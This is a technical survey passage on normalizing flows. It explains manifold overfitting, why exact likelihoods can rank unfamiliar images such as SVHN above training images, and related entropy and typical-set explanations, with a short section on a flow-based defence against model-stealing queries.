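Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane, with x₁ drawn from a standard Gaussian and x₂ always 0. Consider a flow with z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂/w. Its density is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 along the line and w across it. The Jacobian determinant is 1/w, so the log-density at the centre is:

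log p(0, 0) = −log 2π − ln w = −1.838 − ln w

This equals 0.465 at w = 0.1 and 5.070 at w = 0.001, and it grows without limit as w approaches zero. The average log-likelihood of the data is half a nat lower, because points away from the centre have lower densities.

Now take a second flow with z₁ = x₁ − 3. It wrongly places the centre of the data at x₁ = 3, which lowers the average log-likelihood by 4.5 nats at any given width. The averages are:

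| Flow | w = 0.1 | w = 0.001 | w = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct along the line | −0.035 | 4.570 | 9.175 |
| Centred at x₁ = 3 | −4.535 | 0.070 | 4.675 |

The wrong flow with w = 0.001 has a higher likelihood than the correct flow with w = 0.1. Its likelihood grows without limit as the band narrows, even though it never learns where on the line the data are. At equal widths the correct flow always has the higher likelihood, so the likelihood still carries some information about the distribution along the line, but a large improvement in likelihood may come entirely from narrowing the band.

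The effect grows with the number of surplus dimensions. For data with D coordinates and d intrinsic dimensions, making the band ten times thinner adds (D − d) · ln 10 nats. If CIFAR-10 has 26 intrinsic dimensions, as estimated, that would be about 7,000 nats per image. Because the gain depends on d, differences in d can also affect how different kinds of images rank.

### Manifold overfitting

Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*, call this problem manifold overfitting, in which the model finds the surface but learns the wrong distribution on it. They prove that this can happen with any smooth distribution on the surface. For each one, they construct a sequence of full-dimensional densities by adding Gaussian noise to the distribution and making the noise ever smaller. These densities approach the distribution,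 growing without limit at every point of the surface and falling to zero away from the surface.

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples. More data can counteract this, and testing on new examples can expose it. Manifold overfitting can persist even with unlimited data, and comparing training and test likelihoods does not reveal it, because test examples lie on the same surface as the training examples and so receive the same high densities.

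The theorem proves that such sequences exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In small experiments, though, training found similar solutions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trained a VAE on data that took the value −1 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Its outputs, rounded to the nearer value, were 1 with probability 0.53. They also trained an energy-based model, which learns a density up to a constant factor, on points around a circle. It concentrated its density near the circle but put the peak at the top, while the data were most common on the right. Their main comparison on images includes VAEs, energy-based models and autoregressive models, but no flow trained directly on pixels, so it is weaker evidence about flows.

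Manifold overfitting would not by itself produce likelihood inversion. In the theorem's sequences, density falls to zero away from the surface, so a detector would eventually flag unfamiliar images that lie elsewhere. It could still misjudge which images on the surface are common. In their 2024 survey, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues add that the density may grow without limit on a larger surface that contains the data. If that surface also contained images of house numbers, a flow trained on photographs could score them highly, but the theorem does not prove that flows behave this way.

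The same survey proves that if a sequence of full-dimensional models approaches a distribution on a lower-dimensional surface, their densities must grow without limit near the surface and come arbitrarily close to zero away from it. This holds however the models are trained, so no additional penalty can secure both the right distribution and stable likelihoods. In the line example with w = 0.001, a point 0.01 off the line has a log-density 50 nats lower than the nearest point on it. With w = 0.0001, the difference is 5,000 nats. The survey presents this instability as an explanation for why Behrmann and colleagues could not invert some flows numerically.

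### The undefined KL divergence

The usual justification for maximum likelihood is that it minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. The derivation writes this divergence as a difference:

KL = average of log p_data(x) − average of log p_model(x)

Both averages are over the data. If the first exists, raising the second lowers the divergence, because the first does not depend on the model. Data on a line have no density over the plane, so for them the first average does not exist.

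Zhang and colleagues therefore call the divergence ill-defined. The 2024 survey uses a more general definition, under which the divergence is infinite whenever some region has positive probability under the data distribution but zero probability under the model. The line is such a region for every flow. In the example, the divergence is infinite for both flows at every width, so we cannot use it to compare the flows or to show that a narrower band fits more closely.

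Other measures still work, such as the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance you have to move probability to turn one distribution into another. Between the line and the correct flow, it is about 0.08 at w = 0.1 and 0.0008 at w = 0.001, so it shrinks as the fit improves. For the flow centred at x₁ = 3, it stays at 3 or more. However, the Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate accurately, which makes it difficult to use for training.

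### Flows that generate good images

Full-dimensional flows can generate good images, which suggests that the mismatch is less damaging in practice than in these examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Glow can generate realistic images, and TarFlow does much better. Researchers often measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features of generated and real images; lower is better. On ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels, TarFlow reached an FID of 2.66 using all 12,288 latent coordinates. The TarFlow paper lists 1.55 for the best diffusion model, a type that generates images by removing noise in many steps, and 4.06 for a leading GAN.

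Support mismatch can thus be harmless for image generation, since a picture slightly off the surface looks the same as one on it. The FID also depends on how often a model generates each kind of image, so a low value is some evidence against severe manifold overfitting. However, it does not measure the densities the model assigns to unfamiliar images, which detection depends on.

TarFlow also needed substantial added noise to generate good images. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* reports that with ordinary dequantisation noise, generation ran into constant numerical problems and produced no sensible images. It suggests this happened because the flow had to map a very narrow distribution to a Gaussian that fills the whole space. Good images required Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, whereas dequantisation noise has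 a standard deviation of about 0.002. However, TarFlow achieved its record likelihood, 2.99 bits per dimension, with dequantisation noise.

Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with iTARFlow, which they train on a range of noise levels. When the lowest level was too small, training became unstable, which they attribute to the unbounded likelihood near the data manifold. They set the minimum to 0.01.

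### What dequantisation changes

Strictly speaking, the theorem on manifold overfitting does not apply to a flow trained on dequantised images. The added noise spreads each image over a small cube, so the noisy data have a density on the full input space and the KL divergence can be finite.

The noise also caps the likelihood. In units of one pixel level, the average log-density over a cube is a lower bound on the image's log-probability, so it cannot exceed 0 nats. Making the density narrower than the cube lowers the likelihood, because some noisy copies then fall outside the band.

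But the noise covers only one of 256 levels, so a distribution close to a surface remains sharply peaked. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that manifold overfitting can still occur. When they added Gaussian noise to training images, the FID of a VAE on MNIST barely changed, from 184.0 to 185.9. The scores of an autoregressive model improved, although the researchers mark some scores in this comparison as unreliable.

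A rough calculation suggests that flows for photographs are far from the theorem's extreme case of ever-thinner bands. Suppose that CIFAR-10 images lay within rounding error of a 26-dimensional surface, and that a flow had learned this surface. Even at 100 bits for each of the 26 directions, specifying an image's position would take only 2,600 bits, or about 0.85 bits per dimension. The Residual Flow uses 3.28, so its density is much more spread out, either because photographs contain a lot of fine variation away from any such surface, such as camera noise, or because the flow has not found the surface.

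## Exact likelihoods that rank unfamiliar data above training data

Flows trained on photographs give images of house numbers higher likelihoods than other photographs, but flows trained on house numbers correctly give house numbers the higher likelihoods. This pattern appears in coupling, residual and continuous flows. One well-supported explanation is that flows assign high likelihoods when they can predict pixels from their neighbours, which they can do at least as well on simple images of a kind they have never seen. Likelihoods usually do detect anomalies in tabular data, where adjacent columns need not be similar.

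### The 2018 experiments

For *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow models small enough to fit on one graphics processor. They compared the average bits per dimension of held-out images from the training dataset with that of images from other datasets. Lower values mean higher likelihoods.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
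|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, the average house number has a log-likelihood about 2,290 nats higher than the average photograph. Under the model trained on clothing images, the average handwritten digit has a log-likelihood about 610 nats higher than the average clothing image. The whole distribution of scores shifts upwards, so a few outliers do not explain the higher averages. On house numbers, the flow trained on photographs also came within 0.33 bits per dimension of the flow trained on house numbers, which suggests that much of what it had learned from photographs also applied to house numbers.

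Other datasets gave similar results. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the portraits. One trained on ImageNet gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN than to ImageNet, and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The inversion disappeared when the training and test datasets were swapped. A model trained on SVHN gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN, and one trained on MNIST did the same with Fashion-MNIST.

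Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with RealNVP, a VAE and the autoregressive image model PixelCNN. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and Svendsen, 2026) reports it for continuous flows that synthesise speech.

SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the gap, and SVHN still scored higher under a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every input.

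Blank images received the highest likelihoods. The CIFAR-10 model assigned a uniform grey square 0.589 bits per dimension, compared with 15.773 for random pixels, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A detector that flagged high likelihoods instead of low ones would therefore catch the images of house numbers but miss random noise.

### AUROC on older and newer flows

Kirichenko and colleagues measured how well likelihoods from RealNVP and Glow separate pairs of datasets. Kim and Yoon (2026) did the same for a Residual Flow in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, and Bomatter and colleagues did so for a continuous flow trained by flow matching. The table gives the AUROC for each pair.

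| Training data | OOD data | RealNVP | Glow | Residual Flow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.016 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.108 | 0.133 | 0.880 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.529 | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.582 | – |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.997 | – |
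| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | – |

An AUROC of 0.026 means that in about 97% of pairs, the house number has a higher likelihood than the photograph. The newer flows are therefore no more reliable on this test. The continuous flow does slightly better but still ranks about nine in ten pairs incorrectly. Like the older flows, it works well when trained on SVHN.

Portraits and CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to separate in either direction, with scores between chance level and 0.69. Results for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST are less consistent, because the Residual Flow ranks most pairs correctly. Kim and Yoon enlarged these greyscale images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels, so either this preparation or the type of flow could explain the difference.

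### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues trace the inversion to how coupling layers increase likelihood. A coupling layer copies the pixels x_a and transforms the remaining pixels x_b into z_b = (x_b + t(x_a)) · exp(s(x_a)). Larger values of s raise the volume term, but they also push z_b away from the origin, which lowers the base term. Large values of s therefore raise the likelihood overall only if the shift t(x_a) nearly cancels x_b, which requires −t(x_a) to be a good prediction of x_b.

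A single layer shows how much a good prediction is worth. If the prediction error has standard deviation σ and z_b goes straight to the Gaussian base, each changed pixel contributes on average

s − ½σ² · exp(2s)

plus a constant. This is largest when exp(s) = 1/σ, where it equals −ln σ − ½. Halving the error therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for each changed pixel.

Pixels in photographs are easy to predict from their neighbours because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. RealNVP's checkerboard layers can use these neighbours, and so can the layers that split by channels, because an earlier layer has moved adjacent pixels into different channels.

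This strategy does not depend on the subject of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the shifts and scales that a small RealNVP model computed after training on Fashion-MNIST. The network predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, although its training data contained no digits. Its scales were largest in the background and other patches of uniform colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. A larger model trained on ImageNet predicted pixels in celebrity portraits just as readily.

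Simple images can score higher than the training images because more of their area is easy to predict. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 in flat areas and 0.2 in textured ones, and a flow has learned the matching scales of 50 and 5. Each changed value contributes 3.41 nats in flat areas and 1.11 in textured ones. If a photograph is 30% flat and a house number 70% flat, the averages are 1.80 and 2.72 nats per changed value. A checkerboard layer changes 1,536 values in a 32 by 32 colour image, so the house number scores about 1,400 nats higher than the photograph.

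The same reasoning may explain why the inversion occurs in only one direction. A flow trained on smooth images can learn scales that are too large for textured images. If it applies a scale of 50 to a pixel it mispredicts by 0.2, the latent value is 10 and the base term falls by 50 nats.

The latent vectors also preserve the appearance of the input. When Kirichenko and colleagues averaged a digit's latent vector over 40 draws of dequantisation noise, the digit's edges were clearly visible. In another test, they used a flow trained on CelebA and replaced the latent values for the central 10 by 10 square of each image with fresh noise. After inversion, the rest of the picture was almost unchanged and the flow had filled the square with a face, even in pictures from SVHN and CIFAR-10. The flow had learned something about faces, but this evidently had too little effect on the likelihood to give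 SVHN's house numbers low scores.

### Information passed between layers

A flow can still predict pixels accurately when their neighbours are hidden. Kirichenko and colleagues built a three-layer RealNVP model with a horizontal mask. The first layer changes the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changes the top half using the bottom, and the third changes the bottom again. They trained the model on Fashion-MNIST and ran it on MNIST digits.

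The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and appeared to change it little. The second layer reproduced the top half almost perfectly, for digits as well as clothing. A network trained only on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom, so the first layer must have encoded information about the top half in the bottom half. The second layer decoded this information, and the third decoded information that the second had stored. Kirichenko and colleagues call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

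Co-adaptation, like prediction from neighbouring pixels, can raise the likelihood of any structured image. The evidence for co-adaptation comes from a small flow with an unusual mask, where the effect is easy to see. It may also act alongside prediction from neighbouring pixels in standard flows, but this is a hypothesis.

### Changed masks and narrow networks

If these two mechanisms cause the inversion, blocking them should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues first compared checkerboard, horizontal and cycle masks in RealNVP models of the same size, each with eight coupling layers. They designed the cycle mask, which divides the image into quarters and changes each quarter using only the previous one, so information about a quarter must pass through the other three before it can help predict that quarter.

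With the checkerboard mask, the simpler OOD images had higher likelihoods, as usual. The horizontal mask narrowed the gap but did not reverse it on average. With the cycle mask, clothing images had higher likelihoods than digits on average, but CelebA portraits still had slightly lower likelihoods than house numbers.

In the second intervention, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the masks unchanged and added a bottleneck to the networks that compute s and t. The bottleneck is a pair of layers that compresses a network's internal values into l numbers and then expands them again. When l is small, the network cannot pass on enough detail to reproduce its input pixel by pixel.

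Flows trained on Fashion-MNIST with bottlenecks of 10, 50 and 100 all gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits, although the two distributions overlapped more at 100 than at 10 or 50. Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothing about the same. With a bottleneck of 10, the middle layers produced shifts and scales that looked like clothing when the input was a digit, so the flow had begun to rely on what its training images showed.

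The method only partly worked on CelebA. Bottlenecks of 30, 80 and 150 narrowed the likelihood gap between CelebA's portraits and SVHN's house numbers, but SVHN still had slightly higher likelihoods. Kirichenko and colleagues show these comparisons as histograms rather than AUROC values, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other remedies.

The latent dimension stays at 784 for Fashion-MNIST even with the bottleneck. A full-dimensional flow can therefore rank images from this pair of datasets correctly if its internal networks are restricted, so the dimension requirement alone does not force a flow to rank unfamiliar data above training data.

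### What the training objective leaves open

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density p, any finite set of OOD images and any number c, another density has exactly the same training likelihood but assigns at least c to every chosen OOD image. The construction takes three steps:

1. Draw a ball around each training image, small enough that the balls together hold at most half of the probability under p. Leave the density inside them unchanged.
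2. Draw tiny balls around the OOD images, with a total volume of 1/(2c).
3. Move all the probability that lies outside the training balls into the OOD balls, and spread it evenly. This is at least ½, so the density there is at least ½ divided by 1/(2c), which is c.

The new density is zero everywhere else, so it is very different from a trained flow's density, and the proof does not predict which images a trained flow will assign high likelihood. That depends on the network's design and on how training searches for a solution.

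Flows have the capacity to tell the datasets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another, until the log-likelihoods of the second dataset's images fell below a very low threshold (−100,000 for colour images). This separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA and Fashion-MNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in each pair they favoured.

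However, this training did not generalise to other OOD data. A flow trained to reject portraits still gave house numbers about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10 photographs, and one trained to reject house numbers did the same for portraits. Training against one known kind of anomaly therefore cannot replace a detector that works on unknown kinds.

### The same preference in other models

Residual and continuous flows have no masks, yet they also assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs. They may exploit similarities between nearby pixels in other ways, but coupling layers cannot fully explain the ranking. Competing explanations involve the entropy of the two datasets and the volume term.

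Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested how general the preference for simple images is. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under Glow, two autoregressive models (PixelCNN++ and iGPT) and a diffusion model. In each ranking, smooth images with plain backgrounds had the highest likelihoods and busy, textured ones the lowest. The preference therefore also exists among in-distribution images.

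Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, and is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The PixelCNN++ ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with the diffusion model's ranking and 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG file size, in which the images that compress best come first.

Lu and colleagues then retrained Glow on only the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihoods. The new ranking was practically identical to the old one, with a correlation of 1.00. Even after training on a single complex photograph, Glow ranked the test images in much the same order, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 at two points in training. The preference for simple images cannot come from an abundance of simple training examples, since the last model was trained on none.

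This fits the idea that flows learn general rules about pixels, and an autoregressive model also predicts pixels from nearby ones. Lu and colleagues do not offer a full theory of the preference. They found an exception in DINOv2, a network that learns image features instead of generating images. A density score computed from its features had almost no correlation with the rankings of the autoregressive and diffusion models. They attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10.

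### Tabular data

If similarities between neighbouring pixels cause the inversion, it should be rarer in data without them. Kirichenko and colleagues tested RealNVP on two tables of particle-physics measurements, one with 15 columns and the other with 50. They trained on one class of events, treated the other as OOD, and got AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. Flows also detect OOD images better from features that an image classifier has extracted than from raw pixels.

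Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a much larger test on all 47 tables in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. For each table, they trained NICE on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They compared its likelihoods with 13 other detectors.

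NICE had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, ahead of 0.836 for the best competitor. It scored below 0.5 on only one table, a yeast dataset, where its AUROC was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so this dataset seems hard for detectors in general. The averages are somewhat optimistic because Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the same tables.

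They also formally define the failure, with the definition intended to distinguish likelihood inversion from a dataset that is hard for every method. A flow fails if more than a fraction β of the competitors beat it, each by a margin greater than γ. No table met both conditions for values of β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6.

This test is weaker than it sounds, because no competitor beat NICE by more than 0.166 on any table, and the required margin was 0.3. Under the definition, a flow also doesn't count as failing if even one competitor beats it by only a small amount. Lowering γ to 0.002 still produced no failures. The number of tables with an AUROC below 0.5, one in 47, is more informative.

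Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images partly to dimension. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when the training data have sufficiently higher entropy than the anomalies, the margin by which anomalies can score above the training data grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. To test this, they reduced images to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on the result.

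| Training data | OOD data | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

Reducing the number of dimensions made the inversion milder, but even with 30 components the AUROC of every inverted pair stayed below 0.5. The pair that the flow had ranked correctly got worse. High dimension therefore seems to amplify an ordering that has another cause. NICE's AUROC of 0.875 on a table with 1,555 columns, without any reduction, supports this reading.

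In a separate test with two synthetic Gaussians that differed only in their means, the AUROC did fall towards 0.5 as the dimension rose into the thousands. The fall disappeared when Kim and colleagues changed the activation function inside the networks, and they do not attribute it to dimension alone.

Their other explanation is that columns in a table are less correlated than pixels. As an indirect measure of correlation, they divide the estimated intrinsic dimension by the ambient dimension. The result is at most 2% for MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but between 39% and 81% for four example tables. A flow trained on such a table has fewer values that it can predict from others.

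Kim and colleagues add that among the 28 tables where NICE did not finish in the top two, 82% have a ratio below one half. That figure means little without the corresponding share for the other 19 tables. They also left out genetic data, which can have tens of thousands of highly correlated columns, so their results don't show what happens there.

### Detecting attempts to steal a model

Plain likelihoods can also work on images for some kinds of anomaly. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow to protect classifiers that detect intruders in energy companies' networks. An attacker can send such a classifier many queries, train a copy on its outputs and use the copy to design traffic that the original will miss. In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real traffic and generates the queries with a neural network.

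Some existing defences, such as PRADA, check each client's queries for suspicious patterns, so an attacker can evade them by using many accounts. FlowGuard instead scores each query separately with a continuous flow trained on legitimate data, and blocks any query whose log-likelihood falls below a threshold.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs and an image classifier, not on network traffic. For each of two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE, they used 200 attack queries and 200 legitimate images. The attack queries came either from one client or from 100 clients sending two each. They also tested FDINet, a defence based on the classifier's internal values.

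| Defence | MAZE caught, 1 client | MAZE caught, 100 clients | DisGUIDE caught, 1 client | DisGUIDE caught, 100 clients | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| PRADA | 84.0% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 50.0% | 100% | 100% | 53% |

FlowGuard's AUROC was 0.92 for MAZE and 1.00 for DisGUIDE. Its detection rates did not change when the attacker used more accounts, but it blocked about one legitimate query in six. The results come from a single run per condition.

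Schwarzer and colleagues argue that synthetic attack queries score low because they occupy a lower-dimensional manifold than real data. But SVHN has a lower intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10 and scores higher, which counts against this explanation. The queries more likely score low because they lack the smoothness of natural images, like the random pixels that Glow gave extremely low likelihoods. In one illustration, five photographs had log-likelihoods between 8,479 and 16,886, while five MAZE queries were all below −1,300.

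An attacker who knows about the defence could exploit this. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that queries optimised against the flow might narrow the gap, but they did not test any. Smooth, simple pictures might be enough to pass a filter that blocks only low likelihoods. The continuous flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave most images of house numbers higher likelihoods than photographs.

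## Why an accurate density can still give the wrong ranking

A flow could match the distribution of its training data exactly and still give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar data than to the training data. One possible reason is that simple images are packed more tightly than complex ones, which gives them a higher density. Researchers have explained this ranking by entropy, the volume that data occupy and the choice of coordinates. Others argue that an accurate model would give images of house numbers a density of zero, so a flow that ranks them highly must have their density wrong. The disagreement is about probabilities far too small to measure. Requiring equal latent and input dimensions can make the problem worse, but it also occurs in models without this requirement.

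### Entropy

The entropy H(Q) of a distribution with density q is the average of −log q(x) over its own samples. It is high when probability is spread widely and low when it is concentrated. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, use it to split the average log-likelihood that a model p gives to data from Q:

average of log p(x) over Q = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

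The KL term lowers the score of data that differ from what the model has learned. The entropy term raises the score of concentrated data, whether or not they resemble the training data. Training cannot remove this effect, because H(Q) does not depend on the model.

The same identity holds for the training distribution P. If the model p matches P exactly, KL(P ‖ p) is zero, and samples from Q have a higher average log-likelihood than samples from P whenever H(P) − H(Q) is greater than KL(Q ‖ p).

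Suppose P is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model has learned it perfectly. Let Q be a Gaussian with the same centre but half the standard deviation, so its variance is 0.25 in every direction. In nats:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4,359 | 2,230 |
| KL divergence to the model | 0 | 977 |
| Average log-likelihood | −4,359 | −3,207 |

Q gains 2,129 nats from its lower entropy and loses 977 for differing from the model, so it scores 1,152 nats higher.

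A higher average does not guarantee that most samples from Q score higher. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem therefore apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. If the average gap is μ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to σ², a sample from Q outscores a sample from P with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². Here μ is 1,152 and σ² is 1,632, so the sample from Q scores higher more than 99.8% of the time.

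In one dimension, a sample from Q would already receive a higher density than an in-distribution sample about 70% of the time. Adding dimensions makes this wrong ranking nearly certain, which fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that high dimension amplifies an inversion.

Low entropy does not make Q rank above P if Q lies far from the training data. Moving Q's centre by 0.87 in every coordinate would cancel its advantage, and moving it farther would make Q rank below P.

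Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that CIFAR-10 is more complex than SVHN and so presumably has higher entropy, but they did not measure either dataset's entropy, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. A trained model gives an upper limit, because its average bits per dimension on a dataset cannot be lower than the dataset's entropy in the same units. On SVHN, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 0.33 more bits per dimension than the one trained on SVHN itself. The KL term must therefore contribute at least that much, or about 700 nats per image. It lowers the flow's average likelihood on SVHN, but not by enough to bring it below the average on CIFAR-10.

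The Residual Flow's 3.28 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 is also only an upper limit on the dataset's true entropy, which could be lower than SVHN's. Such figures therefore do not prove that CIFAR-10 has the higher entropy.

Kim and Yoon tested the explanation by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC stayed low with very weak noise but approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, or 2.5 of the 256 pixel levels. The noise probably did not raise the AUROC by removing recognisable content, since Kim and Yoon cite earlier work in which replacing images with a uniform colour made the inversion worse.

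However, noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so it may raise the KL term as well as the entropy. Kim and Yoon's theorem guarantees only that a lower limit on the gap rises with the noise, and it does not control the KL term. The experiment is consistent with the entropy explanation but does not distinguish it from the one based on predicting pixels.

### The typical set

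In the Gaussian example, samples from P nearly always lie within two units of a sphere of radius √3,072, or about 55.4. The log-density is highest at the origin, 1,536 nats above its average over P, but the region around the origin has so little volume that samples practically never fall there. Samples from Q lie about 27.7 units from the origin, so they have higher density under the model than samples from P, even though the chance that P produces a point that close is below exp(−977).

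The typical set consists of the points whose log-density is close to the average, here −4,359. In high dimensions, this set contains almost all samples but excludes the points of highest density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) suggests that image models behave similarly, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures that look like SVHN. It proposes flagging inputs outside the typical set, including those with unusually high likelihoods. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between the typical set and the region of highest density.

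Membership of the typical set is a questionable definition of normal data, though. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) considers long strings of ones and zeros in which each digit is a one with probability 0.75, so typical strings contain about 75% ones. With 100 digits, the all-ones string is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular string with 75 ones, yet it is not in the typical set. Replacing one typical string with the all-ones string gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability. The typical set's small size and high total probability are therefore not enough to justify preferring it.

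Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that unfamiliar data can have typical likelihoods by coincidence. If Q's centre moves by 0.87 in every coordinate, its samples have the same average log-likelihood as P's. Nearly all of Q's samples then have typical log-densities, although the two distributions are easy to tell apart.

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, found that flows trained on CIFAR-10 map its images to latent vectors with lengths close to 55.4, as the theory predicts. The same flows also map SVHN images, which show house numbers, to vectors with lengths close to 55.4. Unlike Q in the example, the SVHN images do not lie much nearer the origin, so latent length cannot identify them.

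Osada and colleagues propose that flows map simple images closer to the origin. They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs, which they simplified by averaging neighbouring pixels or made more complex by adding noise. In all five types of flow they tried, simpler images had higher latent densities. In the three flows whose volume term varies between inputs, simpler images also had higher volume terms, so both parts of the likelihood were higher.

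One suggested explanation is that images of house numbers, being unfamiliar, would otherwise lie well outside the sphere, and that their simplicity happens to pull them back onto it. The experiments support the claim that simplicity pulls images towards the origin, but where these images would lie without that pull is conjecture.

### Pixel variance in constant-volume flows

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* compares the two terms of the change-of-variables formula for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. SVHN had slightly lower base terms than CIFAR-10 but clearly higher volume terms, which gave it the higher likelihood overall. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same wrong ranking in a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, so the ranking can occur without differences in the volume term.

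To explain this, they approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around a mean that they assumed both datasets share:

average over Q − average over P ≈ ½ · Tr[C(Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

C is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density at the mean, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the two datasets, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the log-density curves downwards from a peak, data closer to the mean get higher likelihoods. The formula is exact for the Gaussian example, where the second derivative is −1 and the difference in variance is −0.75 in each direction, so the gap is ½ × 3,072 × 0.75 = 1,152 nats, as before.

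For a constant-volume Glow with a standard Gaussian base, Nalisnick and colleagues obtain a predicted advantage for SVHN of

½ · (12.3·a₁² + 6.5·a₂² + 14.5·a₃²)

The three numbers show how much CIFAR-10's pixel variance, summed over all 1,024 positions, exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. In the first channel, for example, the total is 61.9 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6 for SVHN. The factors a₁, a₂ and a₃ depend on the weights the flow uses to mix channels. Because their squares cannot be negative, the formula never gives CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood, whatever weights the flow has learned. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with a similar mean and a smaller variance. As the formula predicts, moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

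They call the approximation crude because its final expression omits the networks that compute the shifts, as if the flow were linear, although the flow needs those networks to predict pixels. Osada and colleagues also object that the analysis implicitly treats the base and volume terms as similar across datasets, when in ordinary flows they differ considerably.

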